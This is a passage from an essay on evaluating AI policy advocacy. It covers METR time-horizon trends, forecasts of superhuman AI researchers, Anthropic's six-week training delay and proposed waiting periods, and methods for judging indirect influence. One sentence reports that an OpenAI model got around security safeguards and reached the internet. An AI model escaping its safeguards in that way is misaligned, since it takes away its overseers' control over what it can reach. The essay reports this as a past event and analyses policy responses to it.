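| Vienna Convention to the signing of the Montreal Protocol | 30 | 8 | 320-fold |
| Proposal of the EU's AI Act to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models | 63 | 17 or 18 | Over 100,000-fold |

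The bottom rows show that, if the trend continues, a process as slow as Europe's would finish in a world its drafters could not have pictured. They are not forecasts, since the trend may well change over so long a period. Some campaigns take even longer. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that American health reform took decades of work, and that more than a decade of campaigning for a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor.

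The measured doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less certain.

METR's chart may not show how soon AI will be dangerous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only about a year and a half of progress. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, the gap is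 widening and legislators have more time than METR's figure suggests. Neither dataset shows what time horizon a model would need before it could cause a catastrophe.

Some forecasters expect very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "superhuman AI researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only an even chance of it happening before 2029. Another revision this large could follow in either direction.

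If they are right, a measure adopted now has about a year to lead to further policies. Legislators would receive California's first totals under SB 53 with only one session left to use them. A crisis can shorten the process, as when Trump signed his order on frontier models about two months after Mythos appeared, but he used powers he already had. An advocate who needs a new law, a new agency and then a treaty can't count on a crisis to speed up all three.

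### Anthropic's six weeks

Another way to get a policy adopted in time is to delay the danger. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

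Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research and development, which makes up most of the work towards more capable models, will continue during the delay.

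If the chance that governments adopt a strong target policy is spread evenly over the year and totals 20 percent, another invented figure, two and a half extra days would add about 0.14 percentage points to the chance that they adopt it in time. This estimate leaves out the delay's direct effect. Anthropic says it is using the time to improve security and alignment, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. If the transfers last, they could easily matter more than the postponement.

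The largest indirect benefit would come from a law that made every frontier developer wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and described Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards that legislation. Lifland's modelling provides a tentative comparison between the law and Anthropic's actions.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
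|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If Anthropic's example raised the chance of the longer waiting period by five percentage points, also an invented figure, it would add an expected three days of delay (five percent of two months). Even this small influence on Congress would by itself match the direct postponement. But the second row assumes that the rule starts in January and covers every incremental improvement to a model, so a real law would achieve less. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique, since officials could learn from Anthropic's trial what counts as a new model and which kinds of research to forbid.

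Rivals might also copy Anthropic voluntarily, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." He gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is plausible, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that candidates may name the practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

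Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. In the formula, this would be a negative indirect effect of Anthropic's whole strategy rather than of the delay. Other critics think the steps are too small to matter much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI is improving itself, in which case the 14-day delays would add up to twelve weeks.

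The obvious evidence of indirect value would be other companies slowing down too, a possibility raised in an Android Authority headline. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic wants them to do so. But a rival's delay would not prove that Anthropic had caused it. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On the same day that Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders also published one, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which was probably in preparation before his came out. Anthropic may have been influenced by OpenAI, or both companies by the events of the summer.

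Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. That makes it easier for a rival to delay too. It also means the delay is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if slowing down became expensive.

### Looking for influence afterwards

Anthropic's earlier promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, may already have had an indirect effect. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. A researcher could test whether the promise influenced the accord by using process tracing, which means listing the evidence they would expect to find under each possible explanation for the accord's position and then looking for it.

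Some evidence of influence is necessary but proves little. Anthropic's promise can't have influenced the officials who wrote the accord unless they had heard of it, but knowing that they had would hardly show that it influenced them. Convincing evidence, such as an early draft that copied Anthropic's wording, is rare.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the promise influenced the accord. If it did, there is a 40 percent chance of finding copied wording, and if it didn't, a 2 percent chance. Finding the wording should raise the evaluator's estimate to about 90 percent, while failing to find it should lower the estimate only to 21 percent. Testimony from people who want the credit is much weaker evidence. If Anthropic would claim influence 95 percent of the time when it had some, and 80 percent of the time when it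 had none, its claim should raise the estimate from 30 percent to only 34 percent.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is looser. The evaluator sets out how a measure is supposed to lead to its result, checks each step, considers what else could explain the result, and looks for more evidence where the account is weakest. For SB 53, the steps might be that companies file incident reports, officials read them, legislators hear about them, and a bill cites them. If nobody in the legislature had heard of any report, the reports could not have helped, though SB 53 could still have helped in other ways. The method can show that a measure played a part, but it doesn't estimate how much the measure changed the probability of the result, which the formula requires.

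Teles and Schmitt doubt that any formal method can estimate indirect value. In their view, judging political advocacy is a craft that depends on knowing the people and the politics. The campaigns for health reform and the carbon cap used similar strategies but had opposite results, possibly because of luck. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that won one campaign may fail in the next. Even an interim victory is hard to interpret, because it can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the campaigners or rouse the opposition.

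They therefore advise funders to spread their money over many bets, judge them together over the longest period they can, and assess organisations rather than single campaigns. A good organisation can notice an opening and change its plans. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles later compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate has to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance, so people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

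Much of Teles and Schmitt's advice fits AI policy. ControlAI's ability to change its message from deepfakes to extinction may be better evidence of its quality than its list of 112 supporters. But they assume that a funder can wait. Luck evens out over many campaigns and years, and a funder who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 has time for very few campaigns. AI safety is also a small field in which funders, evaluators and advocates often know each other. The personal knowledge that makes someone a skilled judge could also make them reluctant to tell a friend that a campaign achieved nothing.

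### What to write down beforehand

An advocate can reduce these problems by writing down what they expect before they know the result. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework that rates a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. If a campaign scored low and nobody expected the score to change, there is reason to doubt a later claim of success. A falling score is an early warning.

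The most useful signs are those that would be surprising if the measure had no effect. For Anthropic's delay and waiting period, an evaluator could write down the following signs now and check for them at the end of 2027.

| Sign | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival adopts a waiting period of at least 14 days | Companies copy Anthropic's practice | The rival had an incident of its own |
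| Congress considers a waiting period, and its sponsors cite Anthropic's trial | The trial made a law easier to write or defend | The sponsors got the idea from the AI Futures Project, which had already proposed it, and added the example later |
| Anthropic keeps to the 14 days after a rival releases a stronger model | A company can keep such a promise under pressure | The new model would have been of little use in research |
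| Opponents of a law say that companies are already waiting voluntarily | The trial encourages complacency | They would have found another argument |

The advocate should also write down how likely each sign would be without the measure. Otherwise, almost anything that happens afterwards can look like success.

Forecasters could try to estimate *p*₁ and *p*₀ directly, by saying how likely a licensing law is if a reporting rule passes and how likely it is if the rule fails. But the two estimates can differ greatly even if the rule has no effect on the law. In an invented example where it has none, there is an even chance that the next legislature will be worried about AI. A worried legislature would pass the reporting rule 80 percent of the time and the licensing law 30 percent of the time, while an unworried one would pass them 20 and 2 percent of the time. The law then passes in 24 percent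 of the cases where the rule does and in 8 percent of the cases where it doesn't, because worried legislatures are more likely to pass each.

A forecaster who reported those figures honestly would seem to have found a gain of 16 points. It would help to ask the forecaster instead about a reporting rule that passed or failed by one vote because a senator was ill. The legislature that passed the rule and the one that rejected it would then be about equally worried, so any difference between the forecaster's answers would be much closer to the effect of the rule.
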